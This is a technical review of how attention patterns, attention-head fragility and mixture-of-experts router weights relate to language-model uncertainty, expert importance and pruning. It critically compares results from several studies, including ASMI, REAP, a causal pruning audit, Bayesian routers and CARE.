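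Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* that RAUQ owes its strength to entropy and not to attention. They ran RAUQ with token probabilities and again with output entropy in their place, and the entropy version usually did better. This does not quite establish their conclusion, because both versions use attention in the same way. A fairer test compares the entropy version with output entropy alone, and on that test attention seems to help a little, though not everywhere. In their results, the entropy version did better than output entropy alone in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by a few hundredths. It did worse in the other five, including all four that used BabiQA, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

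Some methods use attention only to decide which probabilities to count. Van Dijk describes the attention chains of Yinghao Li and colleagues, which use attention weights to identify the reasoning tokens that mattered most for the final answer. This requires the weights to be a fair guide to each token's influence, but it doesn't require their spread to predict whether the answer is correct.

### Answers that hinge on a few heads

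Kim and colleagues propose testing whether an answer stays the same when some attention heads are switched off, instead of measuring the spread of attention. Losing a few heads should make little difference if several carry the same information, but an answer that depends on a single route through the network may change, even if the model gave it a high probability.

Their method, ASMI, works on one layer, about 60% of the way through the network. The model first writes its answer as usual. The method then computes the probabilities of that answer's tokens again in 40 altered copies of the network. Each copy sets the output of every head in the chosen layer to zero with a probability of 15%. For each token, ASMI calculates the mutual information

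MI = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions).

Suppose one copy gives "garden" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The average prediction is 0.5 for each word, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each copy's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both copies had given each word 0.5, the average would have been the same but the mutual information would have been zero. The measure is therefore high when each copy is confident but their predictions conflict. The main version also discounts disagreement between near-synonyms such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

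Kim and colleagues expected the spread of attention to predict correct answers when the model has to find the answer in a supplied text, because attention heads find it. They expected the prediction to fail when the answer comes from the model's memory, which earlier research had located mainly in the feed-forward networks. They tested this on three datasets with supplied passages and, as a control, on TriviaQA without documents.

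They also checked whether fragility adds information beyond the output probabilities. They predicted each answer's fragility from its probability and its output entropy, and kept only the part that this prediction missed. In five of six tests with supplied passages, this remainder identified errors with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60. On TriviaQA it was at chance, at 0.49 and 0.51 for the two models. Fragility therefore adds a little information, though in one of the five tests the effect was no larger than the random variation between runs of ASMI.

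It is concentrated among answers that the model rated as probable. On BabiQA, 31% of the confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the confident and robust ones. The next table compares two ways of discarding half of the high-probability answers: removing the most fragile or removing those with the highest output entropy.

| Dataset | Errors among confident answers | After discarding by fragility | After discarding by entropy |
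|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA, passage supplied | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA, passage supplied | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Fragility is the better filter when questions come with a passage, but the slightly worse one when they don't. Kim and colleagues saw a similar change within one dataset, SQuAD. ASMI did about as well as the answer's probability when the passages were included, but significantly worse when they asked the same questions without them. Adding fragility to a classifier for all answers, confident or not, did not improve it.

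The method can also fail when the model is given passages. For Llama 2 7B on BabiQA, switching off heads hardly changed the output, so right and wrong answers looked equally robust, and the plain probability of the answer was a far better predictor of correctness. An answer can be robust and wrong if many heads contribute to the same mistake.

### Signals an observer can read and confidence a model has

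Attention patterns may predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use them to judge its own answers. Suppose a model often gets the dates of obscure battles wrong, and its attention is slightly flatter on such questions because the names are rare. A probe could learn this pattern and predict the errors quite well. The model might still assign every wrong date a probability of 0.95 and never express doubt. Aiersilan describes the information probes find as "present, but not necessarily used", and van Dijk warns against treating a probe as an explanation of how a model represents uncertainty.

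The spread of attention would be part of a model's confidence only if, besides correlating with errors on a dataset, it kept its meaning from one task to another and changing it changed what the model does, for instance whether it hedges, checks its work or declines to answer. Mohammadpour and Franke's interventions on very small transformers did change what the models did, but they altered a belief in the residual stream, not the attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues, van Dijk, Aiersilan, and More and Pawar only read the attention weights and did not test whether making a head's attention flatter or sharper made the model less or more sure of its answer.

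Kim and colleagues found that switching off the few most critical heads reverses a prediction when its fragility is high and barely affects it when its fragility is low, so fragile predictions do depend on those heads. But the fragility score comes from comparing 40 altered copies of the network, none of which runs when the model answers a question, so the model has no access to the comparison. On BabiQA, the model gave the fragile answers a high probability, but nearly a third of them were wrong. The score is useful there because it differs from the model's own confidence.

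## What gate weights say about an expert's importance

Attention weights mix information from different tokens, whereas gate weights mix the outputs of different experts. An expert's importance for a token also depends on the size and direction of its output and on whether other experts could do the same job, and the gate weight measures none of these. So if a layer gives one expert a gate weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, the first doesn't necessarily matter three times as much for that token. The weights also depend on how the designers built the router.

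### Router designs

Suppose a router applies softmax to the scores of 64 experts, and the top two get shares of 0.10 and 0.05. An even split would give each expert about 0.016, so both are well above average, but together they have only 15% of the total. If the layer uses only these two experts and renormalises, it divides both shares by 0.15 to get gate weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Applying softmax to the two selected scores alone gives the same result. If the layer does not renormalise, the gate weights stay at 0.10 and 0.05.

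Shares of 0.60 and 0.30 would also become 0.67 and 0.33. Renormalised weights therefore show how the chosen experts compare with each other, but not whether they were far ahead of the 62 the router left out. In a layer that uses only one expert per token, the renormalised weight is always 1.

Open models differ in whether they renormalise the selected experts' weights. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports that Qwen3 does and OLMoE does not. Both use eight experts per token, but the eight weights add up to 1 in Qwen3 and only about 0.4 in OLMoE. A weight of 0.1 is therefore above average for a selected expert in OLMoE and below average in Qwen3.

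DeepSeek-V3 replaces softmax with a sigmoid. According to *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), the router passes each expert's score s through a sigmoid separately, keeps the largest values and divides them by their sum. DeepSeek-V3's successor, *DeepSeek-V4*, replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, where softplus is ln(1 + exp(s)). The table shows the gate weights each function gives two selected experts, assuming the layer always renormalises.

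| Function | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores −3 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Sigmoid | 0.546, 0.454 | 0.725, 0.275 |
| Square root of softplus | 0.560, 0.440 | 0.621, 0.379 |

The gap between the scores is 1 in every case. Softmax weights depend only on that gap, but weights from the other two functions also depend on the overall level of the scores. A gate weight of 0.73 in one model and 0.55 in another may therefore reflect the same preference.

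DeepSeek-V3 also adds a bias to each expert's value when it selects experts, but leaves the bias out of the gate weights. Suppose two experts are candidates for the last place, with sigmoid values of 0.60 and 0.55 and biases of −0.05 and +0.05. The biases change these values to 0.55 and 0.60, so the layer selects the second expert, although the first was the better match. It then computes the second expert's gate weight from the original 0.55. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps this method, except that its first few layers pick experts by a fixed function of the token's ID, so the same token goes to the same experts in every context.

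### Load balancing

The biases are there to keep the experts' workloads about equal. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and a layer cannot finish until the chip with the most work does. If eight chips share 8,000 pieces of work evenly, each handles 1,000. If one chip gets 4,000, the layer takes about four times as long, and the other chips sit idle for most of that time. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) notes that uneven use can slow a model down or force it to drop tokens.

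The other reason is to prevent the self-reinforcing imbalance that led Shazeer and colleagues to add a balancing penalty in training. DeepSeek-V3 gets a similar effect by lowering the bias of each overused expert after every batch and raising the biases of the others. DeepSeek-V4 combines these biases with a small penalty on extreme imbalance within a single text.

Neither method checks which expert would give the best prediction. *Affinity Is Not Enough* points out that the biases track how often an expert is used, not how accurate it is. Balancing also makes frequency of use a poor measure of importance. If a layer with 64 experts chose eight per token and balanced them perfectly, every expert would process 12.5% of the tokens, regardless of how much the model depended on it.

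### What experts specialise in

A large gate weight does not necessarily show what kind of knowledge a model is using, because an "expert" may not specialize in a subject such as medicine or law, or in a language such as French. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024) reports no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts chosen in Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. Other early studies found that many routing choices follow the identity of the token.

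Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that an expert specialises in many narrow, mostly unrelated features. They tested this on OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into features people can often interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters on average. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

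One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations cause little interference because the two subjects rarely appear together. Load balancing may also encourage these combinations. If a training batch is mostly medical text, the router must spread medical tokens over all the experts to keep the load even. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many subjects, but it applies well to a penalty on imbalance within one text.

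They also had a language model describe each expert from its features, and had a second model use the description to predict when the router would select that expert. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Predictions from a list of the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting selection would have scored 0.26. Token identity therefore explains a little of the routing and features explain more, but much of it remains unexplained.

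Context affects which experts process a word, at least in some models. In a small model from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), the word "bank" went to almost entirely different experts in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank".

The subject of a text still affects which neurons, the units that make up each expert, contribute most. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in the experts of six models by its expert's gate weight, its own activation and the length of the vector it writes. They then selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text, such as code, medicine or mathematics. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

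Most neurons that were important for only one kind of text were in a small group of experts, and the router sent those experts more of that kind of text. But those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. This would explain why some researchers find experts that favour medicine while others find no medical expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) agrees that routers have to send different inputs to different experts, but argues that the inputs a router treats as similar need not match human categories. A large gate weight on an expert that often processes medical text is therefore weak evidence that the model is using medical knowledge.

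### A causal audit of expert importance

Developers who want a smaller model often delete, or prune, the experts that seem least important. They usually identify these experts from statistics collected while the model runs normally, such as how often the router selects each one. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert.

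The audit used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 60 to 64 experts per layer and select four to eight per token. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also have shared experts that always run, which the audit excluded. The four statistics were how often the router selects an expert, the size of the expert's activations, how much those activations vary, and the expert's average gate weight when selected. Testing each statistic in five layers of each model gave 60 combinations, or cells.

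For every cell, Engmann and colleagues took 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, then set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and measured how much the loss on the next token rose. They repeated this separately for the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic is a good guide to importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

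They expressed the result as Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of 0.23 is small. If the differences followed a bell curve, the highest-ranked expert would matter more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. Because they ran 20 tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. They also required a second test, based on ranks, to agree, and none of the 60 cells met both requirements.

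As a control, they ranked the experts by gate weight for the token in question instead of by a statistic over many tokens. This ranking predicted the damage reliably in only one of 15 cells, OLMoE's last layer, where d was 0.231 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37).

Averaging the effects that Engmann and colleagues list for each cell gives a slightly more positive picture.

| Ranking of the active experts | Average d | Cells with a positive d | Range of d |
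|---|---|---|---|
| How often selected | 0.03 | 10 of 15 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Size of activations | 0.06 | 14 of 15 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| Average gate weight when selected | 0.01 | 8 of 15 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Variation of activations | 0.06 | 12 of 15 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Gate weight for this token | 0.08 | 13 of 15 | −0.11 to 0.23 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, which is true of the average gate weight but hardly of activation size. A weak real effect would look much like the second row. With only 200 positions, each cell's confidence interval extends about 0.14 to either side, so an effect of d = 0.06 could easily go undetected in a single cell. The cells may not be fully independent, but the pattern suggests that the size of an expert's activations is related to its importance, though far too weakly to identify the important expert for a particular token.

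The control also differs less from the other 60 cells than it seems to. The best of the 60, the variation of activations in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, had a d of 0.222. Its main p-value was low enough, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because the rank-based test gave 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the successful control, which is also above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that experiment. The two results are nearly the same size, so treating one as proof of a real effect and the other as noise would be a mistake.

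In another experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues took one layer at a time and removed its active experts in order of gate weight, largest first, at 500 positions per layer. They tested layers 0, 1, 7, 8, 9 and 15, the last. In every tested layer except the last, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, which is like lowering the probability of the correct next token from 0.50 to 0.46. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which is like lowering that probability from 0.50 to about 0.32.

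An expert can be dispensable for most tokens but essential for a few, which these averages don't show. Even in the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at half of the positions. At the worst-affected 5%, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which makes the correct token about 14 times less likely.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning works because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to remove is harmless, not because the statistics identify the dispensable ones. The evidence covers only one kind of text and three fairly small models with many experts. It also comes from removing a single expert at a single position, or several in a single layer, whereas pruning deletes experts from all layers for every token.

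### Experts with large effects

Ternovtsii and Bilak found experts whose removal changes the output a lot, in models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the token's vector and writes along one other direction. When they removed the expert with the largest gate weight in one layer, the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%.

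They also blocked experts they had linked to certain kinds of words. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router would rarely have selected a random expert out of 1,024. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, since the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. The experiment shows that single experts can matter, but a fair test of gate weights would also remove active experts with small weights.

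In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "driver experts", the experts with the largest effect on the model's output. To measure an expert's effect, they changed its router score slightly, ran the model again and recorded how far the output probabilities moved. They then multiplied the drivers' scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. The table shows how accuracy changed across the three models, in percentage points.

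| Task | Drivers' scores raised | Drivers' scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | +0.5 to +2.1 | −4.9 to −8.8 |
| Recognising emotions in dialogue | +3.0 to +5.5 | −8.3 to −11.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.3 to +1.0 | −0.6 to −1.0 |

These results don't contradict the audit, because Hu and colleagues found the drivers by intervening in the model rather than by observing its gate weights. Their search still favours experts with substantial gate weights, since a small change in a score hardly moves a weight that is close to zero. The main weakness is that they did not report scaling the scores of a matched group of other experts, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the router, regardless of which experts are scaled.

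Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts in the early layers whose outputs contain a few enormous values, and removed those experts for every token. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts.

| Model | Experts removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
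| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder tests | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

These "super experts" seem to matter because they create attention sinks. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token, and the experts' huge outputs stay in that token's residual stream, where later attention heads use them as a sink. When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first token lost around 90% of the attention it received, so many heads presumably could no longer avoid adding to the residual stream.

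The audit also included DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the model's two super experts are in layers 3 and 4. Even if it had tested those layers, removing a super expert at a typical position would probably have done little, because a super expert's main effect is on the first token. A statistic averaged over all tokens could miss that effect for the same reason.

### Pruning by gate weight and output size

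Lasby and colleagues developed a pruning method, REAP, that combines gate weights with the size of the experts' outputs. They start from the error that pruning causes. If a layer loses expert j, the router replaces it with the next-best expert, i, whose gate weight is no larger than the one j had. Leaving aside the rescaling of the other experts, the change in the layer's output has a length of at most

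gⱼ × (|fⱼ| + |fᵢ|),

where gⱼ is the gate weight of the lost expert and |fⱼ| and |fᵢ| are the lengths of the two experts' outputs. The replacement varies from token to token, so REAP uses only the part that belongs to expert j. Its score is the average of gⱼ × |fⱼ| over the tokens for which the router selects j, and REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores.

Averaging only over the tokens routed to an expert protects rarely used specialists from pruning. Suppose one expert handles 1% of tokens with an average contribution of length 3, and another handles 20% with an average of 0.5. Averaging over all tokens gives the first a score of 0.03 and the second 0.10, so the specialist would be pruned first. REAP scores them 3 and 0.5, so it keeps the specialist.

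The next table shows average scores on coding tests after Lasby and colleagues deleted half of the experts in every layer, without further training. It compares REAP with deleting the least-used experts and with a method that ranks experts by output size without gate weights.

| Model | Full model | Least used deleted | Output size only | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
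| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

The choice of statistic matters. On the two largest models, pruning by frequency destroyed their ability to write code, while REAP preserved nearly all of it. Most of the improvement came from considering output size, and adding the gate weight usually helped a bit more. It did not help the pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems, where the model scored 0.857 with REAP, 0.864 with output size alone and 0.865 with frequency.

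An expert's importance also depends on the text used to measure it. When Lasby and colleagues calculated the scores on general web text instead of code, the pruned models became much worse at coding, and several could no longer produce coherent answers. So half of the experts can be unnecessary for writing code but may still matter for other tasks.

### How redundancy and output size reconcile the results

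Engmann and colleagues found that which active expert is removed hardly matters, while Lasby and colleagues found that the choice can decide whether a model still works. The number of experts removed explains much of the difference. With a quarter of its experts deleted, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored between 0.551 and 0.554 on coding under all three methods, as Engmann and colleagues would predict. The scores diverged when half of the experts were deleted. A layer can still work after losing one expert if others do similar work, but not after losing all the experts that do that work, and errors from many layers add up.

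An expert with a large gate weight can matter little if other active experts produce the same output. Suppose three active experts have gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and produce the same vector. If the researcher removes the first expert and renormalises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the layer's output doesn't change. If the researcher sets the first expert's output to zero without renormalising, as in the audit, the layer's output keeps its direction but shrinks by half. Even then, the prediction may barely change, because the token's residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers wrote.

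As with attention, an expert's contribution is a weight times a vector, so an expert with a small gate weight can still add a longer vector than one with a large weight. In the audited layers of Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger gate weights tended to move the residual stream further, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. This is partly by construction, since the distance moved is the gate weight times the length of the expert's output. How far an expert moved the stream was only loosely related to its effect on the model's output scores, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.39.

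An expert's importance also depends on the direction of its output, which neither the gate weight nor the output's length captures. Athmaram and colleagues separated direction from weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified the middle-layer experts that the router most often ranked highest for Chinese words about religion, then forced the model to use them on neutral English prompts and measured the probability of English religious words. The probability rose to 3.45 times its usual level when the gate weight was 0.42, about what a top-ranked expert normally gets, but did not rise when the weight was 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. Random experts did not raise it at any weight tested.

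They also did the opposite and removed one religion expert from one layer, on prompts where the router had selected it without being forced. This did not reliably do more damage than removing a similar expert with no link to religion. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the model may have compensated for the missing expert. The religion experts could thus push the model towards religious words when they had enough weight in many layers at once, but the model could do without any one of them.

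## Whether router uncertainty reveals model uncertainty

A model can be sure or unsure of its answer whether its router spreads weight over many experts or concentrates it on one. The spread may reflect uncertainty about which expert to use rather than uncertainty about the answer. *GEMINUS* and *REMIND*, however, interpret routing entropy, which measures this spread, as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

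Suppose a system averages two experts' answer probabilities, weighted by the gate. When asked for the capital of France, both experts give "Paris" a probability of 0.99, and the router gives each expert a weight of 0.5. The gate weights have an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two experts. The averaged answer still gives "Paris" 0.99, and its entropy is only 0.06 nats. The experts are interchangeable on this question, so any other gate weights would also give "Paris" 0.99.

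Someone then asks whether an unopened bag holds an even number of grains of rice. The router gives a weight of 0.99 to the arithmetic expert, which can only assign "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is now 0.06 for the gate weights and 0.69 for the answer.

The link between router uncertainty and model uncertainty is even less direct in a language model, where experts produce vectors instead of answers and every mixture-of-experts layer has its own router. Router entropy might still correlate with errors, for example if rare words both flatten the router's weights and lead to mistakes. Whether it does has to be tested on real models.

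### How easily the choice of experts changes

Li's thesis on Bayesian routers tests Granite 3.1, an IBM model with 3.3 billion parameters, 32 layers and 40 experts per layer, of which 8 process each token. After fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice questions, Li added random noise to the routers' input vectors and checked whether the routers still picked the same experts. In the layers most sensitive to noise, the overlap score, which is the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either, averaged 0.650. Sharing six of eight experts gives a score of 0.60 and sharing seven gives 0.78, so about six usually stayed.

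Li calls the noise minimal, but its size depends on how it is measured. At the level used to compare layers, Li added noise to each of the vector's 1,536 entries with a standard deviation of 1% of the average length of a token's vector. The combined noise is about 39% of that average length (√1536 × 0.01). But most of it lies in directions that don't affect the router's scores, so an expert's score typically shifts by about 1% of the highest score that a vector of average length could get.

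Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) point out in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* that top-k selection is discontinuous, so two routers with almost the same parameters can activate different experts when scores nearly tie. A small change to the token's vector can also change which experts are selected. In top-8 routing, for example, if the eighth expert scores 1.00 and the ninth 0.99, a shift of 0.02 in either score can swap them.

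Such a swap may be harmless. The overlap score counts replacing the eighth expert as heavily as replacing the first, although the eighth has the smallest gate weight. Engmann and colleagues' audit also found that, outside the last layer, removing seven of OLMoE's eight active experts barely raised the average loss. When a router's selection changes easily, several experts have similar scores, as in the Paris example, but the answer can still be certain.

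Li argues that this brittleness contributes to overconfidence, and tests this by making the routers Bayesian in different sets of layers. With the best method, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.015 for the most sensitive layers, 0.103 for the last five layers and 0.194 for the last layer only. However, the sensitive group has about ten layers, so the comparison varies both the number of altered layers and their sensitivity, and a fair test would alter ten insensitive layers.

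### Routers with a distribution over scores

An ordinary router computes one score per expert for each token. In Li's most successful design, a small extra network instead produces a distribution of plausible scores, with an average for each expert and a matrix showing how the scores vary together. The router draws many sets of scores from this distribution, applies softmax to each set, averages the resulting weights and picks the eight experts with the highest averages.

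The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss. In a simpler version that treats the experts' scores as independent, the penalty for each expert is

½ (Δ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1),

where Δ is the change in the average score from the original router and σ² is the variance of the score. The penalty is zero if the average stays the same and the variance is 1, and it rises to 0.70 if the variance shrinks to 0.1. The ordinary loss pulls the other way, because random changes in routing can spoil a prediction. Training should therefore make the variance small where precise routing helps and leave it larger elsewhere. Nothing in the objective mentions unfamiliar questions, so whether the variance rises on them is an empirical matter.

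Li trained the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and measured how well several signals distinguished its questions from those in other datasets. The figures below are AUROCs. The first two datasets contain school science questions, which are fairly similar to the training data, and the other two contain professional law and medical questions.

| Signal | Science, easy | Science, hard | Law | Medicine |
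|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router: entropy over experts | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.679 |
| Ordinary router: output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Bayesian router: entropy over experts | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.692 |
| Bayesian router: variance of scores | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Bayesian router: output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.853 |

The entropy over experts gives some information about unfamiliarity, but less than the entropy of the model's output on three of the four datasets. Making the router Bayesian hardly improves this measure. The variance of the scores is much better on law and medicine, where it also beats the ordinary model's output entropy, but it never beats the output entropy of the same Bayesian model. Someone who already has that model's output probabilities would have little reason to look at the router, unless the two signals work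 better together, which Li did not test.

These tests also measure detection of unfamiliar questions rather than wrong answers. The ordinary model got about a quarter of the familiar OpenBookQA questions wrong, and a signal that only detects a change of subject would miss all of those errors. The change might be detectable from vocabulary alone, since routing depends partly on token identity and medical questions contain many words that elementary science questions lack.

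The Bayesian router improved the calibration of the answers themselves. On OpenBookQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.252 to 0.015, while accuracy went from 74.6% to 74.0%. On medical questions, after separate training on them, the gap fell from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. Li describes temperature scaling, which divides the output scores by a single constant, as a very strong baseline, but did not compare these results with it. Picking experts at random in proportion to their weights, with no Bayesian training, also reduced the gap on OpenBookQA, to 0.107, but lowered accuracy by three points. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from adding randomness to an overconfident model.

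### What the variance keeps and the softmax discards

Two routers can have the same average weights for different reasons. Suppose one router always gives two experts a score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.5. Another router gives them scores of 4 and 0 on half of its random draws, and 0 and 4 on the other half. Each draw gives one expert a weight of 0.982 and the other 0.018, but both weights average 0.5. The entropy of the average weights is therefore 0.69 nats for both routers. The variance of each score is 0 in the first router and 4 in the second, so only the variance distinguishes a stable tie from a strong weighting that switches between experts.

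Softmax can also hide variation in the router's scores when one expert's score is far above the others. If the first expert's score varies between 8 and 12 and the second's stays at 0, the first always gets more than 0.999 of the weight, and the entropy stays close to zero.

Some of the variance may not affect the model. If all the scores rise and fall by the same amount, their variance can be large but the weights stay the same. Such variation could still help identify unfamiliar inputs, but it would be a by-product of the extra network rather than uncertainty that affects which experts run.

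An ordinary router computes a single set of scores, so it has no such variance. The result for Li's Bayesian router is therefore evidence that one can train a router to produce an uncertainty signal, but it does not show that the gate weights of existing models already contain one.

### A temperature that learned nothing

Li also tried a design that needs less computation, in which a small network predicts a temperature for each token. The router divides its scores by this temperature and then picks eight experts at random according to the resulting weights. Ideally, the network would predict higher temperatures for unfamiliar questions, making the choice of experts more random. But the temperature separated the elementary science questions from the medical ones with an AUROC of only 0.512, and from 0.498 to 0.523 on the other three datasets.

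Random selection tends to hurt predictions, so the ordinary loss pushes the temperature down. To counter this, Li subtracted a multiple of the average logarithm of the temperature from the loss, which rewards high temperatures. Li concludes that the ordinary loss outweighed this reward and that the network learned to predict a low temperature for every input. The reward is also the same for every token, so it can raise all the temperatures without making the network distinguish between inputs.

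The model still improved. Its calibration gap on OpenBookQA was 0.052, and its output entropy detected medical questions with an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.762 for the ordinary model. Better results from a model with an "uncertainty-aware" router therefore don't prove that the router's uncertainty signal works.

### Gate entropy on unfamiliar driving scenes

*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that label every pixel of a traffic image as road, car, tree and so on. One expert was trained on highway scenes and the other on urban ones. The researchers froze both and trained a gate on the combined data to weight their predictions. They then tested the system on new highway and urban images, and on 1,421 "ambiguous" images of a kind missing from the training data.

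The entropy of a gate that chooses between highway and urban experts was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images, although one would expect it to be higher on ambiguous scenes. The gate was trained only to combine the two experts on scenes that suited one or the other, and an unfamiliar scene may still have features, such as a wide road, that strongly favour one of them.

Uncertainty computed from the predictions worked better. Pavlitska and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities for each pixel and took the entropy of that average. On the ambiguous images, the resulting estimates were better calibrated than those from a single model or a plain average of the two experts, on every measure except the worst-case error. This entropy rises when the experts contradict each other and when they are all unsure, neither of which the gate's entropy measures.

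The experts here are whole models that can each label an image on their own, so their predictions are easy to compare. An expert inside a language model only outputs a vector for later layers to process. It has no ready-made equivalent of a prediction, and two such vectors can differ without supporting different answers. The result for gate entropy is easier to apply to language models, because their routers also learn only to weight the experts they have. But that result comes from one dataset and only two experts.

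### Using more experts when the weights are spread out

If router uncertainty tracks how doubtful an answer is, a model might do better by using it. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, CARE, in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*. They freeze a language model's parameters and add 16 small trainable experts to the parts they want to adapt. The usual rule runs the top four experts for every token. CARE instead selects experts in descending order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold.

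With a threshold of 0.8, a token whose top two experts have weights of 0.70 and 0.15 gets two experts. If all 16 experts had equal weights, the token would need 13 to reach the threshold, but CARE stops at eight. CARE also adds up to two more experts if the outputs of those already chosen differ a lot. The researchers set the threshold to keep the average at four experts per token, and compared several versions.

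| How the number of experts is chosen | Accuracy | AUROC for unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always four | 52.8% | 0.640 |
| At random | 52.1% | 0.640 |
| By the concentration of the router's weights | 53.7% | 0.640 |
| By concentration and disagreement between experts | 53.7% | 0.668 |

As a control, the random version shows that varying the number of experts does not help by itself, so the router's weights contain information about where extra experts are useful. But concentration alone did not improve the detection of unfamiliar questions. All of the improvement came from the disagreement between experts, and a score based only on disagreement also reached 0.668.

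The gain in accuracy could simply come from leaving out less of the experts' combined output. When the weights are concentrated, the top four of 16 experts may hold 97% of the total, so running more would change little. When all 16 weights are equal, the top four hold only 25%, so the layer leaves out experts that hold 75% of the weight. Saliencro and colleagues prove that, before any rescaling, the error from leaving out experts is at most the missing weight times the length of the longest expert output. Running more experts when the weights are spread out reduces this error whether or not the model's answer is doubtful.

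The number of experts CARE used does not follow the model's error rates either. It used an average of 4.6 experts per token on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 3.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Yet in the paper's main results for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was higher on GSM8K (59.7%) than on MMLU (41.8%). The comparison is rough because the formats differ, but guessing should raise the MMLU score.

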